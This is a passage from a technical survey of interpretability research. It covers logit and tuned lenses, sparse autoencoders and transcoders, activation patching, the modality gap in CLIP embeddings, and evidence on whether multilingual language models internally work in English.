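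Researchers have begun to modify the lens in response. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* groups the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each and combines the results. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-Lens, which calculates the derivatives differently so that fewer errors accumulate. It gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

### From words to languages

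Researchers can identify the latent language from a lens's output by adding up, for each language, the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right answer. This requires knowing the answer in advance. For ordinary text, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, instead generate short continuations from intermediate states and use a program to identify their language.

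They compare this with a probe that does not use the unembedding. For each layer and language, they fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the hidden states of up to 100 prompts in that language. Given a new state h, the probe estimates the probability of language k as

q(k) = p(h | k) / Σ p(h | m)

where p(h | k) is the density of language k's distribution at h and the sum runs over all candidate languages m. Suppose that in the toy model English states centre on (3, 3) and French states on (2, 0), with variance 1 in every direction. The squared distance from (2, 1) is 5 to the English centre and 1 to the French one. The probe gives French 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, though the logit lens gave "dog" for the same state.

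The cluster probe assumes that differences between the clusters reflect language. They could also reflect script, the way the tokenizer splits words, or subject matter, although Bayazit and colleagues found similar patterns across subjects. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the probe always assigns a state to the candidate languages, even when the state is far from all of them.

On real models the probes disagreed systematically, and the logit lens gave the most weight to English. Nobody can observe a latent language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues could not tell which probe was right. They also suspect that the tuned lens partly replaces evidence of intermediate languages with evidence of the final language.

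### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Lenses can find only concepts that have a direction in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions from a large collection of hidden states, in two steps that give the activity of each feature and the rebuilt state:

a = σ(W h + c)

ĥ = Σ a(f) d(f) + b

The function σ sets most activities to zero, either by applying a threshold to each feature or by keeping only the k largest. Each d(f) is the direction of one feature, and there are far more features than entries in h. Training minimises the difference between ĥ and h while keeping few features active. A dictionary with directions for "dog" and "chien" describes (2, 1) with two active features. If the dictionary also has a direction along (2, 1), one feature is enough, so the sparsity objective favours that description.

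The reconstruction is never exact. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, point out that experiments that use only features will miss a signal of interest if it lies in the remainder, h − ĥ.

A transcoder has a similar structure but a different target. Instead of rebuilding a state, it predicts what a feed-forward network will output from what goes in. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, use a version in which a feature that reads from the stream at layer ℓ can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. If z(ℓ) lists the feature activities at layer ℓ, the predicted output at layer ℓ′ is

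m̂(ℓ′) = Σ D(ℓ → ℓ′) z(ℓ) + b(ℓ′), summed over all ℓ ≤ ℓ′

where D(ℓ → ℓ′) contains the features' output directions for layer ℓ′. One feature can thus stand for something that the model would otherwise pass along through several layers, which simplifies the tracing of effects.

Harrasse and colleagues then build an attribution graph for a prompt, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the predicted word. They hold the attention pattern and other nonlinear steps fixed. The graph can show which features contributed to an answer, but not why the model attended to particular tokens.

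They score how multilingual each feature is by the share p(k) of its active text sequences that are in language k:

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k) / log 5

The 5 is the number of languages in their study. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is active equally often in two, and 1 if it is active equally often in all five. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language because an unbalanced mixture could produce more features for the dominant language. A feature with a high score is active in many languages but may not affect the output in any of them, as Nguyen and colleagues found for translation features.

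### Changing a state to see what it does

A hidden state can contain readable information that the model never uses. Suppose the toy state is (2, 1, 5), where the third coordinate records the input language, but no later layer or unembedding vector gives that coordinate any weight. A classifier could identify the language perfectly from the third coordinate, but setting it to zero would not change the output.

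Researchers therefore test a reading by changing the state and letting the rest of the model run. They usually do this in one of two ways:

replacement: h ← v

steering: h ← h + α d

In replacement, the usual form of activation patching, v is a state recorded during another run, the donor. In steering, d is a direction and α sets how far to move the state along it. Adding (−1, 1) to the toy state (2, 1) gives (1, 2) and changes the most likely word from "dog" to "chien", if no later layer interferes. A researcher can remove a concept by subtracting the state's component along the concept's direction. A more precise edit swaps the amounts of two words' directions in a state and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

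Large edits can push a state outside the range that the model normally encounters, and any strange output may then reveal little about how the model works. To avoid this, Belrose and colleagues took replacement values from the model's own states on other texts when they altered the directions that mattered most to a lens.

Interventions can also show whether a lens relies on the same directions as the model. Belrose and colleagues found the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed each from the model's hidden state. At layer 18 of a small Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The Anthropic researchers later found that removing the Jacobian lens's directions on multi-step questions changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing those of the logit or tuned lens. Each group tested its own lens, and the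 second comparison used only concepts with single-token names.

Qian and Scherrer found that sparse features in the later layers of Gemma 3 clearly distinguished between closely related output languages, but changing these features at the last token of the prompt did not change which language the model wrote. This does not rule out that the later features affect the output, because the model may use the same information at other token positions, which the experiment did not change. An earlier signal that switched the output to English behaved like a single direction, but no set of sparse features reproduced its effect.

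### Choosing the donor

A successful patch can also mislead, because a donor state carries several kinds of information at once. Qian and Scherrer designed their main experiment to separate two of them, the content of a sentence and the language to write it in. They looked for sentences that Gemma 3 translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time, and tried four donors:

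- The matched donor comes from the successful translation of the same sentence and carries both content and language.
- The shuffled donor comes from the successful translation of a different sentence, so it has the right language but the wrong content.
- The mean donor averages the states of all successful translations. Averaging shortens vectors, so Qian and Scherrer scale it back to the typical length.
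- The mean-difference donor is a steering direction, the average successful state minus the average failing one. Adding it leaves the sentence's own content in place.

In one set of 980 cases, the successful runs translated into English and the failing runs into another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the patched output by its overlap with an English reference translation. Patching before layer 15 had almost no effect, but the gain from the matched donor rose from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16. The shuffled donor also gave a gain of 28.5, and the mean and mean-difference donors gave 31.8 and 29.4, so the patch had switched the output to English without supplying any content. The matched donor's gain is therefore not evidence that the state at layer 16 carries the meaning of the sentence.

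Content had an effect one layer later, at layer 17, where the gain was 36.1 points with the matched donor and 31.8 with the shuffled one. The effect is clearer when both runs translate into the same language, since a change of language can't then raise the score. In that test, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points at the same layer, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4.

A reading-comprehension test with four possible answers avoids the problems of scoring translations. Patching in the matched state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the shuffled and mean donors stayed at 26% and 24%, about chance. Qian and Scherrer found that the switch to English also came before the content in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, though at different layers.

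## The modality gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's image and text encoders share no layers, so whether CLIP represents pictures and words in the same way depends largely on where the encoders' output vectors lie. Training pulls each image vector towards the vector of its own caption, but image and caption vectors still lie in separate regions of the shared space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

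### The contrastive loss

CLIP learns from batches of N images with their captions. The encoders turn them into image vectors x(1) to x(N) and caption vectors y(1) to y(N), all scaled to length one, so that dot products are cosines. For image i, the training program takes the cosine with every caption in the batch, divides each cosine by a positive number τ, the temperature, and applies a softmax. The right caption then has probability

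p(i) = exp(x(i) · y(i) / τ) / Σ exp(x(i) · y(j) / τ)

where the sum runs over all N captions. The loss for this image is −log p(i), which is zero if the right caption gets all the probability and rises as its share falls. The same calculation in the other direction, from one caption to all N images, gives q(i). The contrastive loss, which many papers call InfoNCE, averages both over the batch:

L = −(1/2N) Σ [log p(i) + log q(i)]

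The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in cosine affects p. If the batch has two captions and the right one leads by 0.36, p is 59% at τ = 1, 97% at τ = 0.1 and almost 100% at τ = 0.01. CLIP learns τ along with its weights. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) report in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that τ starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, so in a trained CLIP a lead of 0.05 over one other caption gives a p of about 99%.

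The formula doesn't compare images with each other or captions with each other. It also depends only on differences between cosines, because an amount added to all of an image's cosines cancels between the numerator and the denominator. These properties allow a gap between image and text embeddings.

Suppose a photo of a dog has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a photo of a car has (0, 0.6, 0.8), while their captions have (0.6, 0, −0.8) and (0, 0.6, −0.8). All four vectors have length one. The dog photo has a cosine of 0.64 with the car photo but −0.28 with its own caption, so it is much closer to the car photo than to its caption. Its cosine with the car caption is even lower, at −0.64, so a search for the caption closest to the dog photo still returns the correct one. The same is true for the car photo. The average of the photos is (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) and the average of the captions is (0.3, 0.3,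 −0.8), which are 1.6 apart.

At τ = 0.01 the loss for this arrangement is about 10⁻¹⁶. Deleting the last entry and rescaling makes each photo coincide with its caption and lowers the loss to about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is a negligible improvement. At τ = 1 the same change would lower the loss from 0.53 to 0.31, so training would favour closing the gap much more strongly.

### Measuring the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as the difference between the two centroids, or averages:

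g = (1/N) Σ x(i) − (1/N) Σ y(i)

The size of the gap is the length of g, which is at most 2 for vectors of length one. CLIP's gap was 0.82 for 5,000 everyday photographs and their captions from the MSCOCO dataset. The vectors formed two separate clouds when plotted in two dimensions. Plots for models that pair text with video, medical images or amino-acid sequences looked similar.

Image and text embeddings can overlap even when their centroids are far apart, if each set is widely spread. Mager and colleagues therefore tested for separation by training a linear classifier to tell image vectors from caption vectors. On a CLIP model they had fine-tuned on MSCOCO with the standard loss, the classifier was 99.98% accurate, and the centroids were 0.88 apart.

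### Cones at initialisation

Liang and colleagues found the gap even in untrained models with random weights. The outputs of a deep network tend to occupy a narrow cone, so unrelated inputs have similar vectors. The average cosine similarity between unrelated inputs was 0.47 for CLIP's image transformer and 0.51 for its text transformer. In an untrained ResNet, an older type of image network, it was 0.99. The cones appeared even when the input was random noise. The effect was small in networks without nonlinear layers. The researchers proved that one common type of nonlinear layer, with random weights, usually makes two vectors more similar.

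The position of the cone depends on the random starting weights. Liang and colleagues initialised one architecture 25 times, ran the same data through each copy, and obtained 25 distinct clusters. Two separately initialised encoders therefore produce embeddings in different regions before training, even if they process the same kind of input.

To find out how much of the final gap comes from initialisation, Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch. The first began with its natural gap of 1.19, which grew to 1.30 during training. Before training the second, they used an orthogonal Procrustes rotation to align the caption embeddings with the image embeddings, reducing the initial gap to 0.04. It then grew to 0.75 during training, 57% of the final gap in the first model. The experiment used only MSCOCO and batches of 64, far less data and much smaller batches than CLIP's own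 training, but the result suggests that initialisation is only part of the cause.

Mager and colleagues also removed the difference in modality. They initialised two small image encoders with identical weights and trained them, without weight sharing, on pairs of distorted copies of the same handwritten digit. At τ = 0.01 the encoders' outputs separated almost at once, and the final centroids were 0.75 apart. At τ = 0.09 the distance was only 0.07, and a classifier could not identify which encoder a vector came from. They had expected to show that the loss itself causes the gap at any temperature, but their results support this only at low temperatures. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap after training in an idealised setting without the causes that earlier researchers had proposed, and suggests the name "contrastive gap" instead.

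### Temperature, mismatched pairs and vague captions

The loss pulls matching pairs together, but at low temperatures it can also favour a gap between the two sets. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and caption embeddings towards each other along the gap vector g, rescaled them to length one, and recalculated the loss. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap no longer raised the loss. When they continued to train CLIP at six fixed temperatures, the two highest, 0.1 and 1, greatly reduced or closed the gap.

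They reproduced the barrier with six artificial image-caption pairs on a sphere, mismatching two so that each image lay closer to the other's caption. Without the mismatch there was no barrier. Real data contain many such cases, including wrong captions and photographs that are hard to tell apart.

Mager and colleagues explain why mismatches have this effect at low temperature. If a wrong caption scores highest, the loss is roughly its lead over the right caption divided by τ. For example, if the right caption has cosine 0.50 and the wrong one 0.60, the loss at τ = 0.01 is about 10. If the cosines were 0.545 and 0.555, the ranking would be the same but the loss would be only 1.3. An encoder that cannot correct the ranking can therefore still reduce the loss by making all the cosines more alike, for example by packing the captions into a tight cluster far from the image.

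The dog and car example shows this. With the last entry in place, the cosine between a photo and a caption equals 0.36 times what it would be without that entry, minus 0.64. The constant cancels, so the loss at τ = 0.01 is the same as it would be without the last entry at τ = 0.028. A large component common to all captions works like a higher temperature. But captions with +0.8 in the last place would blur the choice just as much and have no gap, so pressure to blur the choice explains why the cones are narrow, but not why they are apart. Closing the gap and rescaling in this example also increases the differences between cosines, which may account for part of the increase in loss that Liang and colleagues saw in their test.

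Vague captions could produce the same pressure. "A dog on a beach" describes thousands of photographs, so even an ideal model could not be certain which one it belongs to. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) argues that this imbalance of information triggers both the gap and contrastive models' bias towards objects. It treats the gap as a symptom of changes that make the model's probabilities less certain, but explicitly does not call the relationship causal. Mager and colleagues' digits are evidence that the gap can arise without an imbalance, since neither distorted copy is systematically more informative than the other. An imbalance may still enlarge the gap in CLIP.

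### Does the loss favour a gap?

Some researchers have attributed the gap to insufficient training or to local minima, where any small change raises the loss even though a better arrangement exists elsewhere. These explanations are similar, since in both cases the optimiser has not reached the best arrangement. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) criticises 2023 work with toy datasets for showing the influence of initialisation and temperature without explaining it theoretically. Later papers supply proofs but disagree about the cause.

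Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, studied which arrangement of image and caption vectors gives the lowest possible loss as the batch grows without limit. If the encoders can put vectors anywhere, every image coincides with its caption, and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. If the vectors have to lie in cones, the centres of the cones still coincide. A gap remains only if the images and captions occupy different flat subspaces, and its angle is then the smallest that the subspaces allow. Yi and colleagues conclude that cones do not cause the gap and that it comes from dimension collapse, in which vectors leave some of the available dimensions unused. They found unused dimensions in CLIP's vectors and only partial overlap between the image and caption subspaces.

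Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, replying to an earlier version of this explanation, that dimension collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. In their simulations, two compact clusters started apart with equal variance in every direction, so neither had collapsed, but a gap remained after training. At first, the captions nearest the images receive more than their share of probability from the images, so the loss pushes them away and pulls the farthest captions closer. This flattens each cluster along the line between the two. Once a cluster is flat in that direction, attraction and repulsion along the line cancel if the probabilities are balanced across the batch. The optimiser then aligns the pairs in all other directions and leaves the gap unchanged. The dog and car vectors are an example of this final state, in which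 the gap is at right angles to the differences among photos and among captions.

The two groups agree that the arrangement with the lowest loss has no gap, but they disagree about whether training reaches it. Chowers and colleagues show that an arrangement with a gap can have a loss and a gradient arbitrarily close to zero if each item is closer to its own partner than to any other item's. More training would then barely narrow the gap, which is a problem for explanations that attribute it to insufficient training.

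Their disagreement about cones is harder to reconcile. Chowers and colleagues' theory requires two tight clusters that start apart, whereas Yi and colleagues regard the starting cones as irrelevant, and Mager and colleagues obtained a gap from encoders that started in the same place. Training may preserve an initial gap, even with perfect matching, and may also create one at low temperature when some pairs are hard to match. Liang and colleagues' rotated model, which developed a smaller gap than the ordinary one, is consistent with this explanation, though nobody has separated the two effects in a model trained at CLIP's scale.

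### Shifting one set towards the other

The simplest correction is to move the image and caption embeddings along g and rescale them. Liang and colleagues tried many shifts on five classification datasets and found small gains at the best setting. A smaller gap raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%, while a larger gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, from 90.1% to 90.8%. These figures probably overstate the benefit because they are the best of many results. In another test, widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 made CLIP less likely to give offensive labels to portraits of people from every racial group tested. For white faces, the rate fell from 15.7% to 13.7%.

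Yi and colleagues found that shifting the embeddings lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the shift reduced the angle between the centroids from 75° to 7°, but accuracy fell from 89.0% to 81.0%. Their own method, which keeps only the dimensions that images and captions share, reduced the angle to 5° and accuracy to 86.4%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.4% with the shift and to 62.5% with their method. The theory predicts perfect alignment after their correction, but it assumes that images and captions have matching geometry, and they suspect that CLIP's image and caption embeddings do not.

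Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, explain the harm by a form of hubness. The usual hub is a vector like "chien" in the toy retrieval test, and it has nothing to do with the semantic hub, a shared region of representation. Sato and colleagues apply the term to predictions, where a hub is a class that receives far more than its share of the answers. If one subtracts αg from each image x and adds αg to each class caption t, the score before rescaling becomes

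(x − αg) · (t + αg) = x · t + α x · g − α g · t − α² ‖g‖²

Among the added terms, only −α g · t differs between classes for a given image. This bonus is larger for captions that point further away from the images, whatever the image shows. Across ten datasets, accuracy rose at first as α increased and then fell. At α = 0.5, which brings the centroids together before rescaling, classes with larger predicted bonuses tended to receive more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. At the worst setting, 33,804 correct answers became wrong, and on average 67% of the changes in each dataset went to the five classes that received the most of them. Subtracting the bonus from the scores made predictions less concentrated and in most cases recovered part of the lost accuracy.

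The bonus disappears if g is perpendicular to the differences among captions. In the dog and car example, g · t is −1.28 for both captions, so the shift favors neither. Chowers and colleagues found that the gap in real models is not exactly perpendicular to these differences. They therefore removed the part of g along the directions in which captions vary and moved the captions by the remainder, without rescaling. This move leaves every image's nearest caption unchanged. Their result is compatible with Sato and colleagues' because the harm comes from the part of the shift that Chowers and colleagues remove.

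Although this move leaves accuracy unchanged, it makes the answers less sensitive to errors. Suppose a rounding error changes the last entry of the car caption from −0.8 to −0.55. The squared distance from the dog photo is 2.56 to the dog caption and 2.54 to the altered car caption, so the photo gets the wrong label. Adding 1.6 to the last entry of both captions beforehand makes them coincide with their photos. After the same error, the squared distance from the dog photo is 0 to the dog caption and 0.78 to the car caption, so the photo keeps the right label. Chowers and colleagues found in several models that closing the gap made answers more stable when they added random noise to the captions or stored the vectors at lower precision. Closing the gap also raised accuracy on visual questions when they rephrased the text, although rephrasing breaks the assumptions of their proof.

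### Training without a gap

Mager and colleagues changed the loss instead. Before calculating the cosines, they swap the image and caption vectors of some pairs in the batch, so that images also compete with images. In the toy example, the dog photo might then have to choose between its own caption, at −0.28, and the car photo, at 0.64. It would fail, so the gap would become costly. They trained CLIP further on MSCOCO with this loss and several alternatives:

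| Training | Centroid distance | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, τ learned | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary loss, τ raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Extra terms for alignment and even spread | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

A higher temperature closed the gap but made the vectors much worse at distinguishing similar things. Swapping 1% of pairs removed most of the gap without hurting caption retrieval, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by two points. Part of that gain may come from limiting the harm done by the extra training on MSCOCO. That training probably lowered ImageNet accuracy in every fine-tuned model, since the unmodified CLIP that Yi and colleagues tested scored 63.3% even with a coarser image encoder. Swapping half the pairs narrowed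 the gap further but lost the ImageNet gain.

Comparing existing models may reveal little about the gap, because the models also differ in many other ways. *Two Effects, One Trigger* found that other factors usually overshadow the gap's effect on performance, and Chowers and colleagues say that the size of the model and of its vectors matters more. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) varied size systematically by pairing five image encoders (10 to 352 million weights) with six text encoders (3 to 145 million). On the larger of their two training sets, performance with four of the five image encoders peaked with a moderately sized text encoder and declined with larger ones.

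Larger text encoders spread the vectors more evenly over the sphere but left images further from their own captions, though this second effect was weaker with large image encoders. The gap between the image and text centroids can't exceed the average distance between an image and its caption. Larger text encoders therefore leave room for a wider gap, though the pairs could also move apart in directions that average out. Char and colleagues attribute the decline in performance to overfitting by the text encoder. When they doubled the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the text encoder alone, images and their captions moved closer together, and performance rose by 1.7 to 2.7 points in the four pairings with the largest text encoder where it had declined.

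### Which kind of sharing survives the gap

Yi and colleagues found that cosine similarities are generally higher within each of CLIP's modalities than between them. This gap is evidence against strict co-location of image and text embeddings, but relative co-location still holds, which is all that CLIP needs for retrieval and classification.

The gap can also exist when the image and text embeddings have the same geometry. Shifting one whole set does not change CKA, and in the toy example the photos and the captions have identical internal arrangements. Yi and colleagues cite earlier work that found different neighbours among CLIP's images than among its captions, so CLIP's two sets match only partially at best.

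The gap makes image and text vectors less interchangeable, at least without a correction. If a program is trained only on CLIP's image vectors, caption vectors come from a region it did not see in training. Chowers and colleagues note that some text-to-image systems handle this by training another network that implicitly closes the gap. Vision-language models such as LLaVA also have a gap, between image patches and words, but it must have a different explanation because their language models are not trained with a contrastive loss.

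## Whether multilingual models work in English

Multilingual language models usually learn mostly from English text, and many people have concluded that they translate their input into English, work out an answer in English and translate it back. A 2023 news article, for example, claimed that a chatbot thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

The idea that multilingual models work in English combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a probe can decode English words from intermediate layers even when the input and output are in other languages. A stronger claim is that the model writes in English by default, unless a signal for another language overrides it. The strongest is that the model reasons in English, so its answers depend on an English version of the problem.

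### English words inside Llama 2

The first evidence came from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), who studied Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* The model's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that is still 2.6 billion of its two trillion tokens.

They gave the model three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model had to repeat a word, and in the cloze task, it had to fill in the word missing from a definition. They chose 139 words that are each a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could use the logit lens to read the probability of each version directly. They ran the same tasks in German, French and Russian.

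When Llama 2 translated into Chinese, the lens gave almost no probability to the right word in either English or Chinese in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then fell as that of the Chinese word rose, and the Chinese word became the more probable of the two in the last few layers. The same pattern appeared in the cloze task and in all three sizes of the model (7, 13 and 70 billion weights). In the largest, which has 80 layers, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40, then gave more to English from layer 41 to 70 and more to Chinese from layer 71.

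Wendler and colleagues also measured how far a hidden state h points towards the vocabulary at all. They called this its token energy, E(h):

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u) / average of cos²(u, u′)

Here u and u′ run over the unembedding vectors of all tokens. Token energy was about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the prediction switched from English to Chinese. Therefore, much of the hidden state pointed in directions that the lens cannot decode during the English phase.

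The logit lens can show an English phase even when the model's state contains nothing specific to English. Suppose the unembedding vector is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for its Chinese translation. The first coordinate stands for language, the second for the concept of a flower, and the third for anything else the model needs to store. The state (0, 10, 40) contains the concept but has no language component. Without normalisation, it gives "flower" a score of 8 and the Chinese word a score of 6, so the lens assigns "flower" a probability of 88%. If a later layer adds 10 to the first coordinate, the scores become 2 and 14, and the model outputs the Chinese word.

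Wendler and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They propose that the middle layers work in a space of concepts that lies nearer to English words than to those of other languages, because the model's training data contained so much English. They write that the model's internal lingua franca is "not English but concepts", and that English is a pivot in a semantic rather than a purely lexical sense.

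Translation is a weaker explanation for the results of the repetition task, since copying a word doesn't require it. The lens still showed English first in most languages, though less clearly. For Chinese, the English and Chinese versions of the word rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains this difference. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were. In a language with few whole-word tokens, the lens has fewer directions that stand for complete concepts, so the nearest complete word may be English.

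### Content words and steering vectors

Prompts with one-word answers might not be typical of ordinary writing. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had each of four larger models generate 720 sentences from prompts in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether the logit lens showed its English equivalent. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, for example, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in the middle layers, but no English versions of the articles "du" and "le".

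Nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the intermediate layers, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, prepositions and determiners seldom did. For Mandarin, the share of words with an English equivalent was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, which its developers trained on 23 languages. The mix of training languages doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Mixtral and Llama 3.1 differed even though French and German were well represented in both. The method also overcounts somewhat, because some words, such as "water" in Dutch, are spelled the same in English.

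Schut and colleagues then tested whether changing the hidden states changes the output. They built a steering vector for each topic from sentences about it and added it to the hidden states, along with a second vector to push the model towards the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the generated sentence contained the topic word and the text did not break down into repetition. Vectors built from English sentences worked best, even better than those built from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose topic words in a space centred on English.

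This is good evidence that the models can use a direction derived from English when writing other languages, but it doesn't show that they choose words in English. The models have seen far more English, so they may represent topics more precisely in it, and ten English sentences might give a cleaner direction than ten Dutch ones. Steering vectors for the same topic in different languages also had fairly high cosine similarity, particularly in the early middle layers. Part of the remaining difference came from the language of the sentences.

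A further experiment separated a fact from the language expressing it. Suppose the hidden state for a question about the capital of Canada is the sum of a part for "Ottawa" and a part for the language of the question. A mixture of the Dutch and English states is then

α h(Dutch) + (1 − α) h(English) = Ottawa + α Dutch + (1 − α) English

so the mixture should still give the right answer, with only the language in doubt. Schut and colleagues found that accuracy for the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages, as this predicts. The models tended to give the answer in English. This supports the claim that English is the default output more directly than the lens readings do, because it concerns what the models wrote.

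### Models trained largely on Japanese

If the English phase comes from the training data, models trained on other data should have a different latent language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-weight models. Llama 2 was trained on almost no Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

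The tasks were the same as in the Llama 2 study, with 166 sets of equivalent words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Because most of these words take several tokens, Zhong and colleagues multiplied the lens's probabilities for successive tokens. When the output was Japanese, the lens showed English in the middle layers of Llama 2 and a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent during the repetition and cloze tasks.

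French and Chinese made up a negligible part of LLM-jp's training and of Swallow's extra training. In LLM-jp, the lens gave more probability to Japanese than to English when the output was Chinese, and more to English when it was French. The latent language thus depended on the output language as well as the training data, and the model favoured whichever of its two main languages was closer to the output language. Swallow usually showed both languages, with English ahead, but it broke the pattern of closeness when translating Chinese into French, where it gave more probability to Japanese.

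Zhong and colleagues also examined how Swallow switches from English to Japanese. For 30 word pairs, they calculated the average change in the hidden state between layer 26, near the peak of the English phase, and layer 40, the last. In their example, adding this vector to a state at layer 26 changed the top words from English to Japanese. Most of the change was in a small number of the vector's entries. A shift that is roughly the same for every word suggests that much of what the later layers do is change the language while keeping the meaning.

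### Different probes, different languages

All the readings so far come from the logit lens, which Bayazit and colleagues found to favour English more than the tuned lens or a probe based on clusters of hidden states. They compared up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion weights. They first tested translation between languages other than English, where the right answer is known in every language. English kept a relatively high probability in the later layers of Llama 2, but was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, an openly documented multilingual model in which the target language rose in earlier layers. Accuracy on exam questions in 44 languages increased in the same order, from 28% for Llama 2 to 40% for Aya-23 and 53% for Apertus.

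On exam questions in ten non-English languages, whether a model appeared to work in English depended more heavily on the probe. Between 50% and 75% of the way through Llama 3.1's layers, the logit lens still gave English a high probability, while the cluster probe already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also shifted probability towards the question's language, though it may skip over an English phase.

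The cluster probe's results also varied by model. In Aya-23 it showed a marked but temporary shift to English, so a logit-lens bias cannot explain every sign of English in that model. In Apertus, when the probe assigned a state to a language other than the question's, that language was almost never English. OLMo-2 was trained mainly on English, yet the probe confidently assigned its states to one language at nearly every layer. This suggests that such a model can keep its languages in clearly separate regions, even though the logit lens finds English in some of its states.

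Bayazit and colleagues then followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, up to about four trillion tokens. The two types of probe seldom agreed at any stage of training. Contrary to their expectations, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and often uses mainly English examples, made little difference to the results of either probe.

These results support a limited version of the first claim. English words can often be decoded from the middle layers of models trained mainly on English, especially with the logit lens, but less so from models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Whether a state counts as English depends on whether it is classified by the words it resembles or by the language whose states it lies among.

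### An early switch to English

Qian and Scherrer tested whether English is the default output by patching the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. A lens cannot test this because it doesn't change what the model goes on to write. The two researchers patched only the first step of generation and let the model write the rest of its translation without further patches. They compared 22 pairs of translation directions. One direction in each pair supplied the successful run and the other the failing run. The two directions shared a target language in seven pairs, a source language in nine, and neither in six.

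When the successful run translated into English and the failing run did not, patching at layer 16 switched the output to English with all four donors (matched, shuffled, mean and mean-difference). The matched donor began to outperform the shuffled one only at layer 17. Across the six pairs of this type, between 68% and 94% of outputs were in English.

Switching to languages other than English generally worked less often and at later layers, usually starting at layers 22 to 24. At best, patching turned 44% of Khmer outputs into Chinese and 42% into Hindi, but only 12% of Norwegian Nynorsk outputs into Swedish and 8% of Ukrainian outputs into Russian. Qian and Scherrer conclude that Gemma 3 defaults to English at layers 15 to 16, gains access to the content at layer 17, and settles the final language at about layer 24. The last figure is the least certain because it comes from pairs of closely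 related languages, where patching seldom worked.

They ran the same experiment on two other models. The table gives the layer where each stage began, with its relative depth in brackets.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 (47%) | 18 (56%) | 13 (41%) |
| Content | 17 (50%) | 19 (59%) | 14 (44%) |
| Final language | 24 (71%) | 28 (88%) | 24 (75%) |

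The order was the same in all three models, though the first two stages were less distinct in Llama 3.1. Its switch to English happened gradually over layers 10 to 13 instead of at one layer, and the matched donor already had a 0.7-point advantage over the shuffled one at layer 13.

An experiment with sparse features supports the order of the first two stages. Qian and Scherrer divided the features active in each donor state into those shared by nearly all the successful runs and those specific to the sentence, and subtracted the sentence-specific part. This made the patch 4.6 points more effective at layer 16, but 3.6 points less effective at layer 17 and 18.5 points less effective at layer 28. The sentence-specific features thus became important at the same layer where the matched donor began to do better. The experiment worked only in Gemma 3, because the available autoencoders reconstructed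 the other two models' states too poorly.

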